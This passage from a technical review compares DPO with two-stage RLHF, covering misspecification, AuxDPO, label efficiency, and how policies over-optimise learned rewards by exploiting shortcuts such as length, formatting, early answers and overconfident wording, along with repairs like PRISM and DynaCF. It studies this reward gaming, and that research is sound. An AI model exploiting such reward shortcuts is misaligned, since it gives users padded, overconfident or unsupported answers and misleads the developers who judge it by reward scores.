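Part of online DPO's advantage may come from better supervision, because its labels came from the true reward throughout, while the weak reward model had to learn from a fixed dataset. Freezing layers limits a model, but it is hard to know whether the model can still represent the optimum. The experiment also replaced PPO with a regression on reward differences for stability, so it provides little evidence of how PPO would have performed.

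### DPO as a weighted compromise

In the examples above, a restricted policy at worst failed to improve under DPO. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* shows that DPO can also make it worse, depending on which responses the dataset compares most often. With unlimited labels, DPO's implicit reward is

$$\hat r_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} \sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{ij}\,\|\,p_{ij}(r)\big)$$

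Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of implicit rewards that the policy can express, $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between responses $i$ and $j$, $p^*_{ij}$ is the true probability that raters prefer $i$, and $p_{ij}(r)$ is the probability that reward $r$ implies. DPO projects the true reward onto $\mathcal{R}$. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward, the projection recovers it regardless of the counts. Otherwise, DPO trades off errors across pairs, giving more weight to pairs that are compared more often.

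The paper's example has three responses, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. Call them middling, best and worst. The reference policy is uniform, so its average reward is 1.00. The policy has a single parameter, $\theta$, and produces the three responses with probabilities proportional to

$$e^{\theta}, \qquad e^{-\theta}, \qquad 1$$

A positive $\theta$ favours the middling response over the best one, and a negative $\theta$ does the opposite. The worst response always stays between them. With beta at 1, each kind of pair would need a different $\theta$ for an exact fit:

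| Pair | True reward difference | Implicit reward difference | $\theta$ for an exact fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middling and best | −1 | $2\theta$ | −0.5 |
| Best and worst | 2 | $-\theta$ | −2 |
| Middling and worst | 1 | $\theta$ | 1 |

Only the pair of middling and worst favours a positive $\theta$. If the dataset has 50 comparisons of that pair and 5 of each other pair, it dominates the fit, and DPO settles at $\theta = 0.40$. The policy then produces the middling response more than twice as often as the best one:

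| Policy | Middling | Best | Worst | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly middling against worst | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.895 |
| DPO, ten comparisons of each pair | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| Best available by the RLHF objective | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.42 |

The labels don't cause the failure, since raters in both datasets prefer the best response to the middling one 73% of the time in expectation. Coverage doesn't cause it either, because the reference policy gives every response a probability of one third and each dataset includes comparisons of every pair. Given enough labels from either dataset, an explicit reward model that can express the true reward would recover it, and RLHF could then find the policy in the last row.

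### Adding offsets to the DPO loss

To correct this, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee propose AuxDPO. It adds a trainable offset $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset, so that the loss can fit parts of the true reward that the policy cannot express. Unrestricted offsets could explain the labels entirely by themselves and leave the policy with nothing to learn. The offsets must therefore satisfy

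$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big] = 0$$

which means that adding them to the reward would not change the direction in which RLHF first moves the policy.

In the example, this requires the middling and best responses to have the same offset. The true reward then splits into a part that the policy can express and a part that the offsets can absorb:

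$$(1,\,2,\,0) = (-0.5,\;0.5,\;0) + (1.5,\;1.5,\;0)$$

The two parts fit every pair exactly, so how often each pair appears no longer matters. AuxDPO reaches $\theta = -0.50$ with both datasets, for an average reward of 1.20.

That is better than DPO but still short of the 1.42 that the same policy class can reach. AuxDPO is derived from an approximation of the RLHF objective near the reference policy, which is accurate when beta is large. At a beta of 1, the exact optimum is about $\theta = -1.0$, so AuxDPO moves in the right direction but covers only half the distance.

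The paper also reports tests of AuxDPO on language models. Before preference training, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 25.4% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. The table shows its accuracy after training on UltraFeedback or on pairs built from MMLU-Pro. IPO and DPOP are other variants of DPO.

| Training data | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
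| UltraFeedback | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

AuxDPO also clearly outperformed DPO when training was limited to a model's last layer or a small adapter. This fits the theory, because a policy with fewer trainable parameters can represent fewer reward functions.

It is less certain that AuxDPO helps language models for the reason the theory gives. A large model has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so the constraint may allow no offsets except zero. The implementation for large models replaces the constraint with a penalty, applied batch by batch, and adds a term that stops the offsets from vanishing. These offsets could also help in other ways, such as by absorbing wrong labels. The experiments did not include two-stage RLHF, so they don't show how close AuxDPO comes to it. AuxDPO also used about 82 GiB of memory on most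 of the eight GPUs, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

### How many labels each method needs

Limited data can separate the methods even when both models are adequate. In an early comparison, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, studied linear rewards with $d_R$ features and log-linear policies with $d_P$ features. They measured how far a policy's average true reward falls short of the best possible, without subtracting the KL penalty. With $n$ preference pairs, estimation error adds about

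$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \;\text{ for RLHF}, \qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n} \;\text{ for DPO}$$

Both methods also lose some reward because the penalty constrains the policy, and this loss grows with beta. RLHF can reduce the loss by lowering beta, but in DPO a lower beta increases the estimation error. DPO does best with a beta of about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which makes its error about the same size. RLHF then needs fewer labels than DPO if the reward has fewer features than the policy.

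Nika and colleagues also considered nonlinear true rewards. In this case, RLHF has an additional error that more data cannot remove. DPO's additional error shrinks as beta falls, provided there is enough data to limit its estimation error. This resembles Shi and colleagues' case of a weak reward model and an adequate policy.

Shi and colleagues note that if a linear reward model and a log-linear policy use the same features, the two methods have the same solution and need the same number of labels. In that case, the two error bounds probably differ in form because of the analysis, not the methods.

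### Why the policy may have more to learn

Shi and colleagues argue that RLHF can still need fewer labels when the reward model and the policy have equally many features, because the policy has to learn something more complicated. Their argument makes precise Swamy and colleagues' point that a policy's token scores resemble a Q-function. An explicit reward model only has to learn $r^*$, but for every token except the last, the score that gives the optimal policy is

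$$q^*(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{\le t})}\Big[e^{\,q^*(s\,\mid\, y_{\le t})/\beta}\Big]$$

where $s$ is the next token. At the last token, $q^*$ equals $r^*$. The score depends on the reference policy's habits as well as on the reward, so a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

To prove that this can matter, Shi and colleagues constructed a task with responses of two tokens. The reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of its $d$ features. The reward for the second token also contains a term that depends on many features of the first. An explicit reward model does not have to learn this term, because it is built into the second token's features. The term is the same for every possible second token, so it cancels in the policy's softmax. The policy must therefore learn it as part of the first token's score, which then depends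 on many features instead of $k$.

The paper measures error as the average squared difference between the true and learned reward gaps on the training pairs:

| Method | Error, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Explicit reward, best fit using at most $k$ features | $k\log d\,/\,n$ |
| Explicit reward, with a penalty on the size of the weights | $\sqrt{k\log d\,/\,n}$ |
| DPO | $d\,/\,n$ |

The first two rows are upper bounds. For DPO, the paper proves both an upper and a lower bound of this order, so no method of estimating the policy's weights in this setting does better in the worst case.

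With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, $k \log d$ is about 69, so the error for the best sparse fit would be about 14 times smaller than for DPO, ignoring constants. Real rewards may be less sparse. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Yao and colleagues (2025) in which 4.2% to 7.5% of a reward model's features were enough. At those percentages, if $d$ is 4,096, a typical width for a model with eight billion parameters, $k \log d$ is between 35% and 62% of $d$. The explicit model's error would still be smaller, but by a factor of less than three.

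The result has other limits too:

- **The data are artificial.** The second token of every training response repeats the first, and both methods already know the correct weights for the second token.
- **The lower bound needs a lot of data.** It applies when $n$ is at least of the order of $d^2$, which is about 17 million pairs for a $d$ of 4,096. The version of UltraFeedback in the AuxDPO experiments has about 340,000.
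- **The best sparse fit is hard to compute.** The penalised version is practical, but its bound is weaker. With 17 million pairs and 5% of features relevant, it is about 40 times larger than DPO's. The true error may be much smaller, but the theorem does not establish an advantage for the practical method.
- **Developers do not usually train reward models this way.** Ordinary training does not limit the number of features, and without that limit the theorem gives the explicit model no advantage in this task.

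In an experiment with GPT-2-large and 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, the explicit reward model outperformed the implicit one as the data became scarcer. Sparsity may not be the reason, since the explicit model used ordinary training. Razin and colleagues' finding that implicit rewards depend more on exact wording could also explain this advantage.

### What this means for shortcuts

All these results concern how well a method recovers the reward behind the labels. None of the papers tested labels that favour a shortcut, so the implications for shortcuts are inferences.

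If raters reward early answers, a method that recovers their reward better also learns the bonus for early answers better. A sparse estimator would include the answer's position among the $k$ relevant features and could learn its weight from fewer labels. AuxDPO would also move the policy closer to what the labels favour, including early answers. A weak reward model could be an advantage, because if its final hidden representation doesn't retain how a response began, it cannot learn to reward early answers, whereas DPO can. This would be a loss for RLHF on Shi and colleagues' measure, although the developers might prefer the resulting policy.

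Data efficiency is more clearly useful when the shortcut correlates with quality but raters do not reward it. The shortcut's true weight is then zero, and a method that needs fewer labels should bring the estimated weight close to zero sooner. A sparse estimator can still select the shortcut instead of quality if the two almost always occur together.

The number of comparisons matters most when a policy cannot distinguish the situations in which an early answer is good from those in which it is bad. Suppose raters choose the early answer in 90% of pairs on easy questions. On hard questions, where an early answer is usually a wrong guess, they choose the late answer in 80% of pairs. Beta is 1, and the reference policy answers early half the time. A policy that could tell the two kinds of question apart would answer early 90% of the time on easy questions and 20% on hard ones. A policy that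 cannot tell them apart has to use the same probability for both:

| Method | Equal numbers of easy and hard questions | Nine easy questions for every hard one |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55% | 83% |
| RLHF with an accurate reward model | 60% | 86% |

For DPO, the preference pairs set the proportions. If most pairs come from easy questions, the policy will usually guess on hard questions too, even though the raters clearly preferred late answers to the hard ones. For RLHF, the proportions depend on the prompts used in the reinforcement-learning stage. If developers take these prompts from the same unbalanced dataset, an accurate reward model does not prevent the problem. But they can choose a different mix of prompts for this stage without collecting new labels, whereas with DPO they would have to reweight the existing pairs or collect more on hard questions.

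## How reinforcement learning and offline training act on a learned shortcut

DPO omits the second stage of RLHF, in which the policy trains on its own new responses. Over many rounds, this training can move the policy well away from the preference data. If the reward model has learned a shortcut, the new responses can show it far more strongly than any response a rater saw. DPO generates no responses during training, but it can still raise the probability of responses outside its dataset that use the shortcut.

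### Past the edge of the data

Length shows the mechanism clearly because a response can always be longer. Suppose the learned reward rises by $w$ for each extra token, and the lengths of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probabilities by an exponential of the reward, so its lengths also follow a normal distribution, with the same spread and a new mean:

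$$m + \frac{w\,s^2}{\beta}$$

If the reference policy's responses have a mean length of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 50, and the reward rises by 1 for every 100 tokens, the mean length becomes 225 with beta at 1 and 450 with beta at 0.1. A length of 450 is five standard deviations above the old mean. The reference policy almost never produces anything that long, so if the preference pairs came from it, no rater judged such a response. Raters who preferred 250 tokens to 200 might find 450 tedious, but the reward model has no labels from which to learn this.

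This is over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure stops improving or falls. A preference for early answers has a limit, since no answer can come before the first token. Once nearly every response opens with its answer, the policy can take the shortcut further only through related changes, such as leaving out the working, and only if the reward model also scores those responses highly.

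The same formula describes DPO's optimum if its implicit reward has the same slope. Another problem with DPO is that it can shift probability to responses that appear in no pair. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the reference policy gives a probability of 0.30 to the chosen one, 0.30 to the rejected one and 0.40 to a third that no rater saw. After some training, the probabilities are 0.20, 0.02 and 0.78. The loss has fallen because the chosen response is now ten times as likely as the rejected one. But the chosen response has itself become less likely, and the unseen response has the highest implicit reward of the three. In a network with shared parameters, the unseen responses that gain most are likely to share features with the chosen ones, including the shortcut.

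Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, trace over-optimisation to such responses, whose rewards training can overestimate because no label contradicts it. As a remedy they add a pessimistic term to the DPO loss:

$$-\,\eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is a baseline distribution, which can represent the responses in the dataset, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the term. The term penalises the policy for lowering the probability of those responses. In the example, it would penalise the fall from 0.60 to 0.22 in the combined probability of the two responses that raters saw. A version with an explicit reward can use the same idea, and Chen and colleagues proved that the two versions are equivalent.

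Leaving out the reward model does not prevent over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using DPO and two other direct methods, IPO and SLiC. They varied how far the policy could move from the reference policy and found consistent over-optimisation with all three methods.

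### Length under both methods

Researchers have measured length more often than any other shortcut. An early study, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), ran both PPO and DPO on three preference datasets, using Llama models with seven billion parameters. WebGPT contains human-labelled answers to general questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations in which a model was instructed to write good and bad replies.

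| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always picking the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Ranking accuracy by explicit reward | 62% | 70% | 80% |
| Ranking accuracy by implicit reward | 57% | 62% | 78% |
| Correlation of explicit reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean length before preference training | 100 tokens | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after DPO | 164 | 248 | 68 |
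| Mean length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |

Raters in the WebGPT data preferred the longer response only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet the explicit reward follows length closely. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues examined how the reward models scored individual pairs during training. On most pairs, the two responses received nearly equal rewards. When the difference was large, the longer response usually received the higher reward, even in pairs where raters had preferred the shorter one. A weak pattern can therefore dominate the reward if it is easy to learn and the real reasons for the labels are hard to learn.

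To find out how much of PPO's improvement came from length, the researchers compared responses of similar length from before and after training. Only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. They then replaced the learned reward with one for approaching a target length and trained with PPO again. This policy won 56% of comparisons against the starting model on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, while ordinary PPO won 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges were language models, which may have favoured longer responses. Such a preference can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave even longer responses on WebGPT and RLCD but won only about half the time.

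PPO lengthened responses more than DPO on all three datasets, as one would expect if generating new responses amplifies the shortcut. This is weak evidence, however, because the study did not match the two methods for distance from the reference policy. Responses on Stack were also already close to the 256-token limit, so neither method could lengthen them much more.

Balancing the data so that longer and shorter responses were preferred equally often had mixed effects. On Stack, it removed the correlation between reward and length. The resulting PPO policy wrote shorter responses than the starting model and beat ordinary PPO in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and on WebGPT, the balanced reward model was barely more accurate than chance.

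### One biased reward model, three training methods

A later study comes closer to isolating the effect of generating new responses. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, deliberately biased reward models towards formatting and then trained policies with them. They started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, with all bold text and lists removed. They then added a few pairs in which the two responses differed only in formatting and the formatted one was always chosen.

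About 500 such pairs, or 0.7% of the data, raised the reward model's preference for the bold version of an otherwise identical response from 57.5% to 88%. For lists, the same proportion raised it from 51% to 77.5%. These pairs probably have so much influence because only the formatting can explain their labels. Tie training also isolates one feature, but uses this to remove a shortcut.

Zhang and colleagues then trained policies with a reward model that had both biases, using offline DPO, iterative DPO and PPO. In offline DPO, the starting policy wrote responses to 60,000 prompts, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst response to each prompt. Iterative DPO split the prompts into three rounds and collected new responses from the updated policy in each. All three methods increased the use of bold text and lists, offline DPO the least. Iterative DPO was about as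 biased after one round of 20,000 prompts as offline DPO was after all 60,000. New responses from the updated policy kept increasing the bias, while more responses from the original policy added little.

This experiment concerns the effect of training the policy on its own new responses. It doesn't compare an explicit reward with one that DPO learns from human labels, because the same reward model supplied the labels throughout. The methods' settings were also unequal. Iterative DPO replaced the reference policy after each round, so the penalty no longer held the policy near its starting point. PPO began with a penalty coefficient of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO, and by the formula above a tenfold lower beta moves the optimum ten times as far. Training on new responses probably amplifies a learned shortcut, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

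### When DPO's own pairs contain the shortcut

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, put shortcuts into the training pairs. They compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning, which imitates the chosen responses, and with KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad. Each dataset had one version with the shortcut in 10% of the examples and another with it in 90%. The table gives accuracy on the real task at 10% and then at 90%, averaged over Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

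| Task and shortcut | DPO | KTO | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: correct solutions contain certain words | 77.5%, 78.1% | 80.2%, 80.7% | 55.1%, 56.7% |
| Mathematics: correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 78.7%, 77.9% | 80.0%, 75.1% | 53.8%, 64.3% |
| Questions on a document: correct answers contain a date | 31.1%, 30.2% | 30.4%, 31.7% | 39.9%, 42.3% |
| Questions on a document: every chosen answer is "no answer" | 30.9%, 28.4% | 30.7%, 20.0% | 46.5%, 10.8% |
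| Instructions: correct responses use a three-word vocabulary | 40.1%, 37.1% | 38.4%, 39.9% | 38.5%, 32.9% |

DPO's accuracy changed little in any of these tests. On questions about documents, it scored about 30% whether the shortcut was rare or common. Shuieh and colleagues suggest that preference methods are more vulnerable to surface cues on these questions, but DPO's scores don't support that, so something else must explain why it scored lower than supervised fine-tuning.

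The results do not show that DPO resists shortcuts, either. DPO made one pass over the data at a learning rate of 0.000003, while supervised fine-tuning made three passes at a rate almost seven times as high, so DPO may have changed the models less. The accuracy measure also misses some effects of a shortcut, because a policy that had learned to put a date in every answer could still answer correctly and score full marks. The experiment did not include two-stage RLHF.

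A shortcut does more visible damage when it runs through a whole dataset, as in the single-pair data of *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, where one model writes every chosen response and a weaker one every rejected response. If the first model shows some habit in a fraction $p_c$ of its responses and the second in a fraction $p_r$, the habit alone predicts the labels with an accuracy of

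$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert$$

where a tie counts as half correct. If the first model answers early in 80% of responses and the second in 30%, for example, the position of the answer predicts 75% of the labels. A larger dataset leaves this figure unchanged. An average over the whole dataset can also hide the problem. The first model might answer early more often in mathematics and less often in programming, so that the differences cancel overall, but a policy can tell the two subjects apart and use the shortcut in each.

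In the paper's tests, the small model OLMo2-1B-SFT gained 4.8 points on average across four benchmarks when DPO used responses from many models, ranked by a judge. It lost 0.1 points when the responses came from a single pair of models, averaged over several such pairs. The implicit reward's ranking accuracy and margins were higher on the single-pair data, so developers who watched only those metrics would have picked the worse dataset.

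Length was the obvious shortcut in some datasets. When Qwen3-4B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, the chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in the judged dataset. Responses from pairs of OLMo 2 models had almost no difference in length, and the researchers used a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the response's length. Training on those responses still gave disappointing results. For one of these model pairs, a simple classifier could largely separate chosen from rejected answers to mathematics problems using only formatting, such as bold text and hash signs. For another pair of models, the separation was perfect.

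Drawing the responses from nine models, still without a judge, improved the average result for three of the four models tested. For example, the gain for Gemma-2-2B rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points, though results stayed well below those with judged data. This finding supports the explanation but does not prove it, because the researchers did not remove the formatting differences and measure the effect. The judged dataset also had better information about which response in each pair was best.

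### Repairing the reward before training the policy

Developers can inspect and correct a separate reward model before any policy trains on it. The simplest correction is to remove affected pairs, but Zhang and colleagues found that deleting every pair with bold text or lists would discard 57% of their data and make the reward model less accurate. They had more success with a reward model that produces two scores. It is trained so that the sum of the scores fits the labels, one score follows the amount of formatting, and the other is uncorrelated with it. The uncorrelated score can then serve as the reward. In the best version, the preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, while accuracy on the RewardBench categories stayed about the same or improved.

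PRISM extends this kind of correction to several shortcuts at once. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, measure a set of features $\phi_j$ of each response, such as length, variety of vocabulary, and sycophancy as scored by GPT-4o. They then train the reward model on

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)-\lambda_1 K(y_c,y_r)\big)\big] + \lambda_2\sum_j \mathrm{corr}(r,\phi_j)^2$$

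The kernel $K$ is close to 1 when the two responses have similar features and close to 0 when they differ, so it requires a wider margin on pairs where the shortcut can't explain the label. The last term penalises any correlation between the reward and a feature within a batch. Since $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1, the kernel changes the weight of a pair by only about 5% when the margin is near zero, so the correlation penalty probably accounts for most of the method's effect.

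PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary reward model of the same size from RLHFlow, the project that assembled PRISM's training data. On RM-Bench, which varies style separately from correctness, PRISM scored 71.0% and the best alternative scored 70.1%. PRISM's rewards were almost uncorrelated with length, tone and sycophancy. Ye and colleagues also used the reward model to pick the best of eight responses and to label pairs for DPO. In both cases, the resulting policy won more comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 than policies based on an ordinary reward model or on two earlier repairs. DPO can therefore benefit from a repaired reward model that labels its training pairs.

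PRISM did less well on RM-Bench's hard pairs, in which the correct response is plain and the incorrect one is elaborate. It ranked only 46.9% of them correctly, worse than chance and worse than several of the alternatives. A near-zero correlation over a whole benchmark evidently doesn't stop a reward model from favouring style over correctness within a pair. The method also needs a list of features to suppress, and the paper's list includes helpfulness, which most developers would want to reward.

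DynaCF needs no numerical score for each shortcut, only a way to edit it out. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use simple rules to rewrite the chosen response with less formatting, padding or stock phrasing but the same content. During training they measure how much each rewriting changes the margin over the rejected response. The average change, plus a penalty if the preference flips, gives a sensitivity $s_i$, and the pair's weight in the loss becomes

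$$w_i = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s_i)$$

If the chosen response leads by 1.5 and its plain version by 0.9, the sensitivity is 0.6 and the pair gets 0.4 of its usual weight. The weights have to be recalculated as the model learns. When the researchers computed them only once, before training, the results were worse than with no weights.

| Reward model | RM-Bench, all pairs | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
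| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 69.0% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 73.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 72.2% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 74.2% | 54.4% |

These gains are substantial, though the smaller model improved only from below chance to exactly chance on the hard pairs. Liu, Miao and colleagues tested the reward models on benchmarks but did not train a policy with them.

DynaCF shifts weight to pairs that the shortcut doesn't affect, so it needs such pairs to work. The worked example with biased raters has none, because every pair compares a response that gives the answer early with one that gives it late. If the rewriting moved the answer from one end of the response to the other, every margin would change by 2.20, every pair would get the minimum weight of 0.1, and the fitted reward would not change.

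### Carrying a correction over to DPO

Developers can also transfer an explicit reward to a policy without reinforcement learning. In reward-model distillation, which Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) studied in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, the policy learns to reproduce the reward model's differences:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r_\phi(x,y_1)-r_\phi(x,y_2)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)+\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big)^2\Big]$$

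Distillation gives each pair a finite target, which the DPO loss lacks when a pair has only one label. It also needs no human label for the pair, so developers can include responses that raters never compared. But if the reward model has learned a shortcut, the policy will copy it.

Fisch and colleagues therefore also consider a set of plausible reward models and train the policy for the worst case among them, which adds only a further KL penalty to the loss. This helps when the reward models score a shortcut differently. If they were all trained on labels from raters who favour early answers, they will probably all reward early answers, and the worst case will include that bonus too.

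For a shortcut that developers can measure, DPO may not need a separate reward model at all. Chen and colleagues let the reward keep whatever preference for length the labels contain and subtract a penalty $\omega$ per token only when choosing the policy. Solving for the reward as in the original derivation of DPO then gives

$$r(x,y) = \omega\,|y| + \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

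where $|y|$ is the length of the response. In the loss, the length term explains part of each label, so the policy no longer has to. AuxDPO's offsets absorb part of the reward in a similar way, but there the training finds them, while here the developers choose $\omega$.

The same change would work for early answers. In the worked example, suppose developers replace the length term with a bonus of 2.20 for every early response. Training then fits the policy only to the preference for right answers. With beta at 1 and a uniform reference policy, the policy gives each of the two right responses a probability of 40% and each of the two wrong ones 10%, wherever the answer appears. The developers must know how large the bonus should be. Too small a bonus leaves some of the shortcut in place, and too large a bonus teaches the policy to avoid early answers.

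### When a repair moves the bias elsewhere

Removing one shortcut can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. They scored the responses with a strong public reward model and subtracted a penalty for every hundred tokens. They ran each setting four times.

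| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Mean confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the model also became more confident, its confidence became less informative, and it answered far fewer factual questions correctly on TriviaQA. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed these problems. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the starting model's level, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the decline.

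Lamparth and colleagues explain that qualifications take up space, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models tend to favour confident wording anyway. The formula for length at the start of this section can be extended to show the general mechanism. If length and confidence jointly follow a normal distribution under the reference policy, lowering the reward's weight on length by $d$ changes the mean confidence by

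$$-\,\frac{d}{\beta}\;\mathrm{cov}(\text{length},\,\text{confidence})$$

Suppose that, under the reference policy, response length has a standard deviation of 50 tokens, confidence has a standard deviation of 0.1, and their correlation is −0.5, so more confident responses tend to be shorter. With beta at 0.1, reducing the reward's weight on length by 0.001 per token shortens the average response by 25 tokens and raises average confidence by 0.025. If the correlation were +0.5, the same reduction would lower confidence by 0.025. The side effect on confidence therefore depends on the reference policy, which a reward model benchmark does not include.

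The paper proves this by constructing four cases with the same reward model, repair, benchmark data and true reward. Only the reference policy differs. Every possible benchmark score is identical across the four cases, but the trained policies turn out differently. One improves without picking up another bias, the second improves but picks up a different bias, the third exchanges one bias for another without improving, and the fourth gets worse because the repair went too far. Developers have to look at responses from the trained policies to tell these outcomes apart. The result applies to DPO-style methods as well as to RLHF.

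Published repairs have had similar side effects. Lamparth and colleagues used five reward models to re-test a method that adjusts rewards for length after training. Across all prompts, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model that other researchers had retrained to remove several biases. It preferred the version with a list in 84% of cases, up from 68.5% before the retraining.

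A model penalised for one shortcut does not always switch to another. In the GRPO experiment, the researchers found no significant change in sycophancy under a length penalty. An increase might have been expected because, in 14,375 responses to people describing a personal conflict, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not.

Working through a problem before answering takes tokens, so a length penalty favours responses that skip the working. The penalty may therefore have pushed the model to answer earlier in its responses. This may have contributed to the loss of accuracy on TriviaQA, but the experiment did not record where in a response the answer appeared.

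The theorem also limits what the results for PRISM and DynaCF can establish. DynaCF's evidence comes entirely from benchmarks of the kind the theorem covers, which include RewardBench and RM-Bench. The PRISM experiments did test policies, but reported only their win rates and length. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. They recommend using the repaired reward with at least two reference policies, either to select the best of several responses or to train a policy, and then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the resulting responses. For a repair aimed at early answers, developers would also need to count how often the trained policy answers before reasoning and how often those answers are correct.

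## Ranking candidates: where the two methods part

A trained model often has to choose among candidates as well as write. It may pick the best of several drafts, put search results in order, or decide which of two answers another model should imitate. After preference training, developers can score a candidate in three ways:

| Score | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward | $r_\phi(x,y)$ | The first stage of RLHF |
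| Implicit reward | $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ | The policy and the reference policy |
| Likelihood | $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ | The policy alone |

The equivalence between the two methods covers only the two rewards. Under its conditions they differ by $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is the same for every candidate, so they rank the candidates identically. The likelihood under the optimal policy contains a further term:

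$$\log\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} + \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x) - \log Z(x)$$

A candidate can therefore rank high by likelihood because the labels favour it or because the reference policy already did.

### How likelihood can hide a shortcut

In the worked example with biased raters, the reference policy gave all four kinds of response the same probability. Suppose instead that it usually reasons before it answers. The rewards stay the same, and with beta at 1 the optimal policy becomes:

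| Response | Reference policy | Trained policy | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, late | 60% | 48% | 1.39 | −0.21 |
| Right, early | 5% | 36% | 3.58 | 1.98 |
| Wrong, early | 5% | 9% | 2.20 | 0.60 |
| Wrong, late | 30% | 6% | 0 | −1.60 |

Both rewards rank a wrong early response above a right late one. Likelihood ranks the right late response first, and it ranks the right response higher in every training pair. It agrees with 80% of the raters' labels, the same share as a reward for correctness alone. The share of early answers has risen from 10% to 45%, but a developer who looked only at likelihoods would conclude that the model had learned to value only correctness.

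Whether the optimal policy's likelihoods hide the shortcut depends on beta. When beta is below about 0.33, the reward outweighs the reference policy's probabilities, and the optimal policy gives the wrong early response a higher likelihood than the right late one. At a beta of 0.1, the wrong response is about 280 times as likely as the right one.

Ranking by likelihood also tends to favour short candidates, because each extra token lowers a response's total probability. If tokens have an average probability of 0.8, a bare five-token answer is over a billion times as likely as a hundred-token response that works through the problem first. The ranking can therefore favour unsupported answers even when no rater preferred them.

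### Ranking accuracy by likelihood

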